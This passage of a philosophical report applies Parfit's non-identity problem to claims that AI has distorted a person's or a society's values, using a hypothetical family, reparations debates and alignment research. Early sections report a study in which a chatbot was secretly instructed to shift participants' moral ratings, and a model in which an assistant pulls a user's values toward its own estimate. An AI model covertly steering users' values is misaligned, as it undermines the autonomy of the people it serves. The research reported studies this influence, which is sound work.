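# The non-identity problem for comparisons with a society without AI

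## Comparing today's values with those of a society without AI

The non-identity problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about choices that affect who comes to exist. Suppose a choice gives a person a hard start in life, but that person would never have existed under any other choice. If their life is still worth living, it is hard to argue that the choice made them worse off, since they would not have had a better life otherwise. The name comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who used it as the title of a part of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* covers later debates about parents who could have waited to have a child, climate policy, and reparations for historic wrongs.

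A similar problem affects the common claim that artificial intelligence (AI) has distorted a person's values, or a whole society's. People who say this often mean that those values differ from what they would have been if nobody had developed and used AI. They treat the values of the society that would then have existed, the no-AI society, as a value baseline, meaning the set of values against which one compares actual values to judge whether, and how much, something changed them. But widespread use of AI affects who meets whom and therefore who is born, so over time the no-AI society has fewer and fewer people in common with the actual one.

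Nobody seems to have published on exactly this problem. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) discusses power stations and buried waste, and others have written about the climate and slavery. This report extends their arguments to AI and values, and notes where it does so.

### Why anyone wants values that AI has not touched

Developers want AI systems to act on human values, an aim that researchers call alignment. The systems also change those values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put both directions into one mathematical model of people with personal AI assistants. In its simplest form a number $V$ stands for what a user values and $M$ for the assistant's estimate of it. At every step the estimate moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward the user,

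$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t,$$

and the assistant's influence shifts the user by $\alpha(M_t - V_t)$, a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back toward the estimate. Suppose that a user and her assistant both start at 0 and that some experience then moves her to 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$ (invented numbers, in their equations) and nothing else acting on her, the two close in on each other and meet at $\lambda/(\alpha+\lambda)$, which is one third. She has lost two thirds of her change of mind to an assistant whose only job was to follow her.

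Tomašev and colleagues assume this pull rather than measure it, and their full model includes other influences that would also move her, such as friends and experience of the world. But the example shows why people want to know what she would value without the assistant's influence. A developer who now asks what she values will get the answer "one third", which the assistant helped produce. In the model, setting $\alpha$ to zero removes that influence. Outside the model, people use a society without AI for comparison, for purposes that are easy to confuse.

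One reason to compare today's values with those of a society without AI is to find evidence of AI's influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that anyone who says an AI system influenced someone must answer the question "relative to what?" Their answer is how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a small version of this baseline in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to push high ratings down and low ratings up, and other acts with a chatbot that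 avoided moral questions.

Among the 26 participants who had given ratings on both sides of the midpoint, the low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and were at 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings of the acts that the neutral chatbot handled stayed at about 5.4 throughout. Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern, though Teng and colleagues report control analyses that exclude it. The study is small and its chatbot was instructed to persuade, so it provides little evidence of how far ordinary use shifts people's judgments, or for how long. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a temporary shift toward personal focus after people interacted with language models. The study by Teng and colleagues is relevant here as a same-person comparison, since the same people supply both the baseline and the changed ratings.

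People also use the baseline to measure a complaint against AI. On the usual account of harm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls comparative, a choice harms a person only if it leaves them worse off than another choice would have. Philosophers state this account for wellbeing. If it also applies to values, the size of my complaint depends on how far my values differ from the ones I would have had, provided the change is for the worse. The European Union's AI Act already contains a roughly similar comparison. It bans some manipulative AI systems, and the conditions listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* include significant harm, actual or likely, and a decision that the person or group would not otherwise have made.

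Another question is whose values, or which of one person's values, should have authority over an AI system. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. If the assistant itself talked her out of her worries in the meantime, her later wishes look like a poor guide. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system built to satisfy current preferences may shift or manipulate them, and that there is no obvious way to tell legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones. The no-AI baseline is attractive because it seems to let us follow the preferences Alice would have had without the assistant, without judging whether each change was a good one.

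Following the values Alice would have had in a society without AI has more drawbacks than it seems. Carroll and colleagues, who count this among the possible objectives for an AI system, observe that it gives up any improvement the system might have helped a person make. Advertisers, preachers and television would also have influenced Alice in that society, and we would need a further argument to show that an AI system should obey the values they left her with.

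Different uses of the baseline can lead to different verdicts on the same case. Suppose that long talks with an assistant lead a man to care about the suffering of farm animals, which he had always ignored. The baseline gives good evidence that AI changed his values, but he probably has no complaint. Even with that evidence, it remains an open question whether an assistant should now follow his old values or his new ones.

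Some charges that AI distorts people's values can be made without a comparison to a society without AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for, among other things, signs that users might come to make value judgments "inauthentic to their values". This alternative test compares a person's judgments with that person's own deeper values, but it has its own problems.

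### Ken, Mina and their country

This section uses one hypothetical family throughout. Ken was born in 1990. His sister meets her partner through an AI matching service, and in 2027 the couple conceive a daughter, Mina. In 2060, Ken is seventy and Mina is in her early thirties, and both have relied on AI assistants for most of their adult lives. Both rank personal success well above duties to neighbours, and surveys show that this ranking, once rare in their country, is now widespread. A critic claims that AI distorted Ken's values, that it distorted Mina's, and that it distorted their country's.

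Ken's case is the ordinary one. His parents conceived him long before AI came into wide use, so he is one of the shared people, those who live in both the actual society and the no-AI one. What he would have valued without AI is therefore a question about Ken himself. It is far harder than anything a two-week experiment can answer, because it covers half a lifetime.

The question "What would Mina have valued without AI?" has the same grammar as the question about Ken, but it has no answer, because she would not have existed. Without AI, there would have been no matching service of that kind, and her parents would never have met. Mina is one of the AI-dependent people, who would never have been conceived if there had been no AI. Parfit quotes a woman who enjoys wondering which people we would be today if our mothers and fathers had chosen different spouses, and remarks that she ignores the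 answer, "No one". He was writing about parents and children in general, but the remark applies directly to Mina.

Her parents might have met anyway, at a wedding for example, but a meeting would not be enough for her to exist. Parfit argues that a child they conceived even a month or so earlier or later would in fact have been a different child, so the meeting would have to lead to the same conception at nearly the same time. Because this is a claim about what would in fact have happened, it remains possible that she would have been born, but the chance is small enough to ignore for practical purposes.

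A more serious reply is that we can easily picture Mina without AI, as the same girl, born in the same year, growing up with no assistant. That comparison is valid and does refer to her. But it describes a history in which AI brought her parents together and she then grew up without it, which is not a society without AI. Someone who makes that comparison has changed the baseline and should explain why they chose the new one.

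The non-identity problem affects all three uses of the comparison. If Mina would never have existed in a society without AI, the comparison can't support her complaint that AI gave her worse values than she would otherwise have had. An engineer also can't make her assistant follow the values she would have had there, because there are none. Researchers can still show that AI changed which values are common among people her age, but not by comparing her with a version of her who grew up without AI.

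The country falls between the cases of Ken and his niece Mina. It exists in both histories, under the same name and perhaps with the same constitution. Today's population includes people like Ken, who exist in both histories, and people like Mina, who exist only because of AI. The society without AI includes people who were never born in ours. Comparing the values of the two populations is therefore a different-people comparison, and the critic's third claim, taken at face value, is one. Nothing said about Mina shows that such a comparison is impossible, since two populations can hold different values whoever their members are, as the people of two countries do. It is less clear what justifies the critic in calling the difference a distortion.

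### An unknown answer and a missing one

Mina's case can seem to be one of ignorance, because nobody knows what the society without AI would have been like, and so nobody knows what she would have valued in it. On this view, much the same is true of Ken.

Medical statisticians distinguish between a value that is unknown and one that doesn't exist. Suppose a trial scores patients' quality of life one year after treatment. If a patient moves house and never returns the questionnaire, she still has a quality of life, but the researchers don't know her score. If a patient dies in the eighth month, he has no quality of life at one year to score. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* (2018) calls any outcome due for measurement after a participant's death "undefined", apart from the fact of death itself, and *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* (2026) uses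 the same word for the quality-of-life score. If a treatment affects who survives, the survivors in the two treatment groups may no longer be the same kind of people, and simply comparing their scores can mislead about what the treatment did. One remedy is to ask about the effect only among patients who would have survived under either treatment.

Neither paper is about AI or unborn people; the parallel is this report's. Ken resembles the patient who moved house, and Mina, who doesn't exist in the no-AI society, resembles the one who died. The corresponding remedy is to ask how AI changed the values of people who exist in both societies. If anything, Mina's case is starker. The patient who died was in the trial, so the researchers know whose score is undefined, but nothing in the no-AI society's records shows that Mina is missing.

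Suppose those records were complete, with every diary, ballot and private doubt of everyone who lives in the no-AI society. We could look up Ken and read what he values at seventy. We would find no entry for Mina, because she never exists in that society. Perhaps her mother has a son there with another man, but nothing we learned about him would be about Mina.

Better data and models can improve an estimate of an unknown answer, but they cannot help when there is no answer to estimate. A statistician could use Mina's age, schooling and temperament to predict, perhaps very accurately, the values of similar people in a world without AI. The prediction would still be about those people and not about Mina, however wide its margin of error.

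### "Ken's niece" is not always Mina

The sentence "without AI, Ken's niece would have cared more about her neighbours" can be true, and we might even have good evidence for it, but it does not show that AI did anything to Mina's values. In the no-AI society, Ken's sister may well have had a daughter, Ada, with someone else. The sentence would then compare Mina with Ada, because "Ken's niece" is a role description that can pick out different people in different possible histories, while the name "Mina" always refers to the same person. Parfit noticed the same looseness in the words "her child", which can cover any child that a woman might have. He thought that a claim in such words may be true but does not mean that anything was worse for the actual child.

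People refer to one another by their jobs, and AI changes who holds a job much faster than it changes who is born, so role descriptions matter well before Mina can vote in the mid-2040s. Suppose the chief justice of Ken's country cares less about privacy than the chief justice of the no-AI society. The same judge may hold the post in both histories, and years of work with AI tools may have changed her mind. Or the two chief justices may be different people, both alive in both histories with the same views in each, and AI only affected which of them got the post. "AI changed the chief justice's values" could describe either case, but someone's values changed only in the first.

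Some jobs may soon have no person in them to compare. Sharma and colleagues summarise an argument by Kulveit and others that, as AI grows more capable, it will outcompete people and displace them from roles in the economy and in culture. Comparing people by role becomes difficult even if this happens in only one job. If a newspaper has replaced its film critic with a language model, "the film critic" refers to a human being in the society without AI and to software in ours. The reviews may well express different values, and readers may have reason to mind, but the critic who lost the job may hold exactly the values she always held.

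## 1976 to 1984: how large choices came to be seen as changing who is born

In the late 1970s several philosophers noticed that a large choice, such as a country's energy policy, affects who will later be born as well as how well they will live. This was hard to reconcile with a popular view of morality, on which a choice is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jan Narveson summed up the view in 1976 by saying that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people".

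Thomas Schwartz, a political scientist, argued that a policy that succeeds in changing the distant future also changes who lives in it, so nobody alive then will be better off because of it. He concluded that we do not owe such policies to our distant descendants. Partridge, in *The Future*, grants that every effective attempt to alter the future changes who the members of future generations will be, and concludes that we can deal with them only as a class. In a passage that Carter quotes in *Can We Harm Future People?*, Schwartz had considered a similar response, that the same society could exist with different members and could be worse off even if no member was. He rejected it. A critic who says that AI distorted the values of Ken's country relies on something like the idea Schwartz rejected.

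*Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil* (Adams, 1979) begins with a much older and more extreme claim. Leibniz told people who wished God had given them more strength to resist temptation that then "you would not be you", because God would have made another creature instead. Adams explains this by Leibniz's view that each possible individual exists in only one possible world, meaning one complete way things could have gone. Any difference in events makes a different world, so none of us could have existed if even one actual evil had not occurred. Taken literally, this means that neither Ken nor his niece Mina would exist in the no-AI society. It would not even be true that Ken would have been on time if he had caught an earlier bus.

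In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), Kavka argued that which people will exist depends heavily on the conditions under which we and our descendants have children. He called this the "precariousness" of existence. In one of his examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a wealthy man as a slave. If they had refused and had a child anyway, it would very probably have been a different one. So if the slave's life is worth living, it is hard to say that the contract made that child worse off, although Kavka thought the couple's conduct outrageous.

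### A month or a second

Parfit had been publishing on possible people since 1976, and *Reasons and Persons* gave the argument the form that most later writers discuss. He begins with the Time-Dependence Claim, which says that if your parents had not conceived you when they did, you would never have existed. Taken strictly, the claim covers even a delay of a few seconds, and he expected disagreement about delays that short. A child conceived within a few days of the actual time would have grown from the same ovum but almost certainly from a different sperm cell, one of millions, and so would have had only some of your genes. Parfit suspects that there is no true answer to whether that child would have been you, though he knows that many people believe every question about identity must have one.

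Parfit settles on a more cautious claim, that anyone who had not been conceived within a month of the time they actually were would in fact never have existed. After a month, the ovum would be different as well as the sperm.

One reason to accept the cautious claim is the Origin View, which holds that each person could only have grown from the particular pair of cells they did grow from. (Identical twins grow from the same pair, so the view needs some adjustment, but this does not affect the argument.) If Mina's parents had conceived no child in the month they conceived her, no child would have grown from that ovum and sperm.

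People who reject the Origin View can also accept the cautious claim. Some of them think that a person's most important characteristics settle who that person is. Parfit imagines that Plato's parents never had children and that another Greek couple had a son who wrote *The Republic*. On this rival view, the son would have been Plato. But people who hold the view would admit that, if Plato's parents had been childless, no other couple would in fact have had such a son. To deny this, they would have to believe that if Napoleon's mother had been childless, someone else just like him would have invaded Russia in 1812. They can accept the cautious claim because it concerns only what would have happened, and they disagree with the Origin View only about what could have happened.

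Some of the best-known illustrations depend on more than the cautious claim. In 1974 British television closed down an hour early because of a miners' strike, and Parfit says this affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. If a couple conceived that week instead of some months later, the cautious claim implies that a different child was born. But the strike may also have moved a conception from midnight to eleven o'clock, and then only the disputed claim about seconds implies a different child. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes the bolder position that a delay of split seconds would very probably change who is conceived.

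The number of AI-dependent people therefore depends on which claim we use. Under the bold claim, a phone notification that delays a couple by ten minutes may produce a different child, while the cautious claim leaves this open. A matching service that introduces two people who would otherwise never have met produces a different child under either claim. Mina's case is of this kind, so what we say about her doesn't depend on small differences in timing.

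### Three kinds of choice

Parfit sorts choices by whether they change who ever lives and how many people ever live. Same People Choices change neither, Same Number Choices change only who lives, and Different Number Choices change both.

Someone who leaves broken glass in a wood makes, for practical purposes, a Same People Choice. A child cut by the glass a hundred years later would have walked through unharmed if it had been buried, so the harm is an ordinary one even though the child was not yet born when the glass was left. Most of our moral thinking concerns choices like this. Same Number Choices are also easy to reason about, but Parfit admits that they are uncommon, since a choice that changes who exists will seldom leave the total number of people exactly the same. Insofar as anyone chose to have AI at all, that was almost certainly a Different Number Choice, because matching services,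 new jobs and new ways of spending an evening are very unlikely to leave the number of births unchanged.

Parfit also concedes that we can sometimes ignore a choice's effects on who exists. Very many ordinary choices affect who exists and how many people there are, but we usually cannot predict how, and he thinks we can then treat the choice as a Same People Choice. This concession is about how to decide what to do, so it does not let a critic of AI go on talking about what Mina would have valued in a society without AI. The critic's claim is about what would have happened, and Mina would not have existed in that society, even if we ignored this when deciding.

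### The girl's child

Parfit's simplest case is a Same Number Choice. A 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start, which has bad effects throughout his life, though it will still be worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and could have given that one a better start.

We tell her that she will regret having a child now, and she replies that this is her own affair. We answer that it is not entirely her affair, because having the child now will be worse for him. She has the child anyway. But if she had waited, this boy would never have existed. Some philosophers hold that causing someone to exist cannot benefit them. If they are right, her decision was still not worse for him, because a life worth living is no worse for him than never existing. If they are wrong, her decision was good for him.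 He has no complaint on either assumption, so Parfit doesn't need to choose between them.

Parfit still believes that she should have waited, as do most people who consider the case. His essay on energy policy describes a second girl, who knows that an illness will make her sterile within a year, so she must have a child now or not at all. Her child gets the same poor start as the first girl's child, yet there seems to be little or no objection to her choice. Since the effects on the two children are alike, the objection to the first girl's choice must depend on the other child she could have had.

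Saying that waiting would have been better for "her child" treats the two possible children as one. Parfit compares this to saying that a general always makes his the winning side. The general might do this by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, and only the first shows military skill. The sentence "AI made young people in Ken's country care more about success" is similarly ambiguous. AI may have changed what particular young people care about, or it may have led to the birth of different young people who care about success from the start.

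### Depletion

In Parfit's other main case, a community must choose whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. If it chooses Depletion, the quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries than under Conservation. After that it will be much lower for many centuries, because people will have to find substitutes for what their ancestors used up. In one version of the case, the people living after the decline are about as well off as we will be on average over the next century. In a milder version, they are much better off than we are now. In both, they are worse off than the people who would have lived under Conservation.

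The policies also produce different people. They affect the details of everyone's life, including jobs, homes, journeys and evenings out. As a result, some people marry different partners, and couples who would have married anyway have their children at different times. Those children grow up and have children of their own, with partners who may also owe their existence to the policy. The proportion of people who would not have been born under the other policy therefore grows over time, which Parfit compares to ripples in a pool.

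Parfit thinks it plausible that after one or two centuries, nobody in the community would have been born whichever policy it had chosen. His 1983 essay put the figure at two centuries. He offers no calculation for either estimate, but asks readers how many of them would exist if nobody had ever invented railways or motor cars (the 1983 version mentions only railways). The question makes the estimate believable but gives little evidence about how quickly the change happens. Whether AI changes who is born faster than railways did is an empirical question.

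Now suppose the community chooses Depletion. For several centuries, millions of people have a much lower quality of life than people would have had under Conservation. But their lives are worth living, and they would not have existed under Conservation. The reasoning about the girl's child therefore applies to each of them, and the choice is worse for nobody who ever lives. Some writers infer that there is no objection to the choice. Parfit finds that very implausible and gives up the view that what is bad must be bad for someone. He proposes instead to compare the people who live with the people who would have lived, whoever they are.

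Two cases in Parfit's essay show that remoteness in time does not cause the problem. In one, a lazy technician does not check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. We can assume that the same people would have been born if he had checked it, so his choice was worse for them. In the other, a community adopts a risky energy policy that makes it slightly richer but leads to a similar catastrophe two centuries later, whose victims would never have been born without the policy.

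The general adoption of AI resembles the risky policy, because without it Mina would not exist. But suppose that in 2040 an engineer carelessly adjusts the assistant she uses as a schoolgirl, and it makes her more contemptuous of her neighbours. That engineer is in the technician's position, because Mina is already alive and would have been the same person with a better assistant. A complaint about a particular product can therefore be valid even when a complaint about AI as a whole is not. The application to AI is this report's, but it follows closely from the contrast between the two cases.

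### The argument about values

Parfit wrote about how well off future people are. The argument below is this report's own and is about what people value instead. In it, "AI" means the development and use of AI as a whole.

1. If there had been no AI, Mina's parents would not have conceived a child within a month of the time when they conceived her.
2. If a person's parents had not conceived her within a month of the time when they did, she would never have existed.
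3. A person has no values in a history in which she never exists.
4. AI distorted a person's values only if there are values that she would have had without AI, and hers differ from them.
5. AI harmed a person by shaping her values only if it left her worse off than she would have been without AI.
6. Mina's life is worth living, and a life worth living is not worse for a person than never existing.

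Conclusion: AI did not distort Mina's values, and it did not harm her by shaping them.

Premise 1 is a factual claim, and it is true in the story because an AI matching service introduced Mina's parents. *Persons in Prospect* points out that the usual description of the non-identity problem also depends on an empirical assumption, in that case about the effects of environmental policies. Premise 2 is metaphysical. It is Parfit's cautious claim and has wide support. Premise 3 is hard to deny. Together, the three premises imply that there is nothing Mina would have valued in the no-AI society.

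That alone does not show that AI didn't distort her values. The argument also needs premise 4, which states a common meaning of "distorted", though it may not be the only one. Someone who thinks AI plainly did distort Mina's values should probably start by rejecting this premise. Premise 5 applies the comparative account of harm to the shaping of values. Parfit uses the same kind of comparison in his reasoning about the girl's child, but he rejects the further inference that if nobody is worse off, nothing bad has happened. The conclusion therefore leaves open whether it is bad that so many people in Mina's generation hold the values they do.

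If Ken's name replaces Mina's, the argument fails at premise 1, because he is one of the shared people. Premises 2 to 5 are as true for him as for her. The failure shows only that evidence could support the claim that AI distorted his values, not that the claim is true.

Ken's position depends on an assumption about when the two histories separate. Research on AI began decades before his birth in 1990. If nobody in the no-AI society ever did that research, its history separates from ours in the 1950s, and by 1990 his parents might have married other people. We have to imagine instead that the histories are the same until after his conception, and that AI then fails to come into wide use. This seems fair, since the critic is complaining about the AI systems that Ken used, but if a critic dated the split earlier, fewer people would exist in both histories.

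A subtler worry is that Ken's lives in the two societies may have little in common. In a note to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that his parents had taken him to Italy at the age of three and that he had grown up Italian. As an adult, he might then share no memories with the man he actually became. He thinks we should still say that both lives would have been his, but allows that identity may not have its ordinary significance when the lives differ so much. Ken was already an adult when he began to rely on AI, so his two lives share several decades. A shared person who had an assistant from infancy would be closer to the Italian case.

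### Where the analogy is loose

By "worse off" Parfit means, broadly, having a lower quality of life. He assumes only rough comparisons, so two people may not be exactly equally well off even if neither is worse off than the other. It is still clear what counts as a decline, and his diagram of Depletion shows the quality of life falling below the level it would have reached under Conservation. We cannot draw a similar line for what people value without first deciding which values are better. Suppose Mina ranks personal success above duties to neighbours, while people in the no-AI society mostly rank them the other way round. Calling this difference a decline takes a further judgement, and the quality of her life cannot settle it, since ambitious people may live well and dutiful people badly.

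The assumption that a life is worth living also matters less here. Parfit needs it, because if the girl's child had a life worse than nothing, he might well have a complaint against her. The argument about values relies on it only in the part about harm. If Mina's life were wretched, she might have a serious complaint about being brought into existence, but there would still be no values that she would have held without AI. Quality of life may have something like a zero point, below which a life is worse than none, but nobody has described a point below which it would be better to hold no values at all.

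Parfit also gives some weight to what the people affected would say. He describes a middle-aged man who wrote to *The Times* after a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and they had struggled while he was small. He now found his life well worth living, and he was outraged by the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never been born. Parfit accepts the suggestion, but he thinks the letter counts against basing this judgment on the man's right to a good start in life, since the man is glad to be alive and could waive such a right.

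Mina's contentment with her values is weaker evidence than that man's contentment with his life, though she may be as content as he was and may say that she would not exchange her values for her grandparents'. The man could look back on his hard early years and judge that his life was worth having in spite of them, but when Mina approves of putting success first, she judges by the values that the critic thinks AI distorted.

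## 1979 to 2019: attempts to keep the same person in the comparison

Descendants of people who suffered historic wrongs face the non-identity problem when they seek reparations. Meyer (2006), in *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution*, describes Robert, a present-day descendant of slaves. If nobody had kidnapped his ancestors in Africa and enslaved them, Robert would most likely never have existed. Compensation normally aims to leave a person as well off as he would have been without the wrong, but for Robert there is no such state. Herstein (2009), in *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals*, cites the philosopher Stephen Kershnar, who concluded that slavery did not harm the descendants of slaves. Herstein finds this conclusion offensive and wrong, but accepts that defenders of reparations must answer it.

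Mina faces the same difficulty, since she owes her existence to the thing she might complain about. Several philosophers have looked for a comparison in which Robert, or someone who can stand in for him, appears on both sides. They were not writing about AI, and the applications to Mina in this section are this report's own.

### A wrong that comes after conception

In 2003 Bernard Boxill suggested that descendants could complain about a wrong committed after their conception. Butt (2013) retells his example in *Inheriting rights to reparation*. Two slaves, Tom and Beulah, win their freedom, receive no compensation, and later conceive a daughter, Eulah. At every moment after Eulah's conception, the government owes her parents reparation, but it never pays, and as a result she probably grows up in ignorance and hardship. Eulah would not have existed without slavery, but if the government had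 paid when Beulah was a week pregnant, Eulah would still have been born, and her parents would have had more to give her.

George Sher made a similar but more cautious argument in 2005. Parents who have more can generally provide more, so if parents who are owed compensation don't receive it after conceiving a child, the child is "probably" worse off. Andrew Cohen later set out to complete the argument. Meyer describes the children in such cases as harmed since conception. He applies the ordinary comparative account of harm to the descendants of Palestinians who lost their homes. In his view, whoever withheld the compensation owed to the first generation made that generation's children worse off, and the same reasoning extends to the grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

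### Mina raised with less AI

The closest parallel to Eulah's case involves Mina's mother, Ken's sister. Suppose that by 2027 an assistant had made her care less about her neighbours, and that the company behind it owed her a correction, or at least an explanation. She is one of the shared people, so we can ask what she would have valued without AI. If the company had put things right a week after Mina's conception, Mina would have grown up with a mother who thought differently about neighbours. Mina would have existed either way, so the company's failure to put things right affected her.

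Mina also has a more direct complaint, about the AI systems she used herself. The engineer who carelessly adjusted her assistant in 2040 is one example, but the same reasoning covers everything companies and schools did from the day of her conception. A critic can therefore compare Mina as she is with Mina raised from conception with less AI, or with better-designed AI systems. The previous section's argument about values does not apply to this comparison. If we change "without AI" to "with less AI after Mina's conception", its first premise is false, because her parents conceive her on the same day in both histories.

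Sher and Boxill want to justify compensation, so they must show that somebody failed to perform a duty. The critic can make the comparison without showing this. But to call the result a distortion, the critic must show more than that Mina's values would have been different.

Butt criticises other writers for imagining a single failure to pay, usually just after the child's conception. In one of his examples, a hit-and-run driver injures a woman who is about to start a medical degree. Prompt payment would have let her take up her place. Without it she takes a worse job, and years later it would take a much larger sum to compensate her. Since the driver could have paid on any day, her actual life can be compared with many alternative histories, and the choice of date can greatly change what she is owed. Mina's school could likewise have removed its AI tutors when she was four or when she was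 fourteen, with different effects on her values. Conception seems the least arbitrary starting point, because any later date leaves some of AI's influence on Mina in the baseline.

Butt also quotes a more general doubt from Janna Thompson, who argues that "there is no fact of the matter" about what people would have chosen to do. Parents who received compensation might have gambled it away or given it to someone else. If she is right, the problem also applies to Ken, because what he would have valued at seventy without AI depends on many choices he never faced.

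Thompson's point probably doesn't make these comparisons useless, but it may mean the answer is a range. If Mina ends up caring more about her neighbours than she actually does in nearly all the ways she might have grown up with less AI, that would support the critic, even if none of those lives is the one she would have had.

### What the comparison leaves in place

To keep Mina in the comparison, the critic must leave everything before her conception unchanged. The matching service still introduces her parents, who raise her with whatever values they had already picked up from AI. Her teachers have used AI for years, and the adults around her have learned some of their ways of talking about success and obligation from chatbots. Mina could learn these values and ways of talking from her grandmother without ever using a device.

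In an invented example, a survey scores how strongly people rank personal success above duties to neighbours, from 0 to 10. Mina scores 8. If the same parents had raised her in the same town, with as little AI as possible from conception, she would have scored 6. People her age in the no-AI society average 3. Comparing Mina with herself gives a shift of two points. A critic who objected to the gap between 8 and 3 must find another way to describe the remaining three points, between 6 and 3, because they are not a change in anything Mina would have valued.

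The shift also depends on when a person was conceived. Suppose Mina has a brother, conceived in 2037, who also scores 8. By then AI has had ten more years to influence his parents, his teachers and everyone else, so he would have scored 7 even if he had grown up with little direct contact with it. On this measure AI has shifted his values by only one point, although he holds the same values as his sister and was born into a society that AI had changed more. If AI had influenced the whole culture thoroughly enough, a child conceived late in the century might show no shift.

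Meyer and Sher accept that claims to compensation tend to weaken over time, though for a different reason. Meyer argues that as the years pass, more of how descendants fare results from actions for which they and the generations in between are responsible. Something similar applies to Mina by 2060, because she has spent her adult life choosing which assistant to use and when to take its advice. The critic therefore has to decide how many of the two points to attribute to those choices. The critic has some reason to attribute fewer than Meyer's reasoning would imply, since an assistant that influenced Mina as a child may also have influenced her later choices.

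### Herstein's objections

Herstein (2008), in *Historic Justice and the Non-Identity Problem*, criticises the later-wrong reply, mainly because he thinks it misses what descendants are complaining about. The reply treats the harm to them as the end of a chain: each generation was owed something, did not receive it, and was therefore less able to provide for the next. Herstein points out that some historic wrongs have delayed effects that skip a generation. If the parents suffered nothing, nobody owed them anything, so the chain is broken.

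An AI company could do something like this. Suppose that in 2025 it trains a model that harmlessly runs the matching service, and that in 2040 it uses the same model in Mina's school, where the model teaches children to despise weakness. Mina cannot complain that the company failed to repair an injury to her parents, because it owed them nothing, but she can complain that it installed the model in her school, or kept it there, after she was born. The effects of slavery can continue after every slaveholder is dead, but a school's AI tutor works only as long as somebody runs it. Herstein's objection is therefore less damaging here than it is for reparations, although it still applies to influences that need no upkeep, such as a fashion that chatbots started in the 2020s.

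He also argues that the later-wrong reply justifies reparations for the wrong reason. Descendants of slaves say that slavery harmed them and that the people responsible for slavery are responsible for that harm, but the reply gives them a complaint about later officials who did not pay. It changes the complaint about Mina just as much. The critic began by saying that AI distorted her values, and now says that certain companies and schools failed to protect her from it after 2027. This may well be the better complaint, since it concerns people who could have acted differently, but it is no longer a complaint about AI as a whole.

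Herstein's remaining objection is that the later-wrong reply makes it hard to explain why Eulah's claim differs in kind from that of anyone else who would have gained if the government had compensated Tom and Beulah. A shopkeeper to whom they owed money would also have gained (this report's example). Herstein thinks Eulah's claim differs because she belongs to a wronged group and can be harmed when the group suffers, though Heyd argues in *Group Non-Identity and Historical Justice* that groups have a non-identity problem of their own. The objection matters for compensation but does little to weaken a claim about Mina's values, because that claim is about how something affected her, whoever else it affected.

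### The same child in another community

The philosopher Ramon Das keeps the same person in the comparison by comparing people's lives with the lives they would have had if they had grown up elsewhere in their own time, rather than by looking for a later wrong. Suppose that French colonial rule harmed Haiti. Phillipe, a poor Haitian alive today, might never have existed without that rule, so we cannot say that he would have been better off without it. But he is very probably poorer than he would have been if a French family had adopted him at birth, and that comparison refers to nothing before his conception.

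Das sets three conditions. It must be fairly easy to imagine the person growing up in the other group, the change must make a morally relevant difference to the person's life, and it must be plausible that the historic event harmed or benefited the groups. He doubts the method works for descendants of American slaves. Black and white Americans do not live in separate places as Haitians and the French do, and it is far from obvious that a black child would be better off with a white family in a mostly white neighbourhood.

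The method would compare Mina with the woman she would have become if she had been adopted soon after birth by a family in a community that uses little AI, such as a farming valley whose people refuse AI assistants on religious grounds. This comparison removes much of what the previous one left in place, because she would have had different parents and teachers and heard different talk at the dinner table. If she would have scored 3 in the valley, like people in the no-AI society, this comparison might seem to account for the missing three points.

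But the valley differs from Mina's town in much more than its use of AI. Its people share a religion and depend on one another at harvest, and either could explain why a child who grew up there would put neighbours first. The valley also differs from the no-AI society, where ordinary people live without AI because nobody developed it. The people of the valley have chosen to refuse it and may have become stricter in reaction to the world outside. As AI spreads, the communities that still do without it are likely to become more unusual, and so less useful for comparison.

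Another difficulty is that the comparison works equally well in reverse. If Mina's parents had adopted a baby from the valley, that child would have grown up with different values from the ones the child has now. In Das's example we know which life is worse, because one is much poorer. We can't rank two sets of values in the same way, so the comparison cannot show which upbringing distorts a child's values. Das's third condition also has to be satisfied first. He wants to show how a harm to a whole group reaches its members, and he takes the harm to the group as given. A critic who follows him would need independent grounds for saying that AI had damaged the values of Mina's community.

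The method can still provide some evidence. If children who moved into many kinds of low-AI communities, religious and secular, rich and poor, all came to value neighbours more, religion would be a less likely explanation for the difference and AI a more likely one.

### A looser notion of the same person

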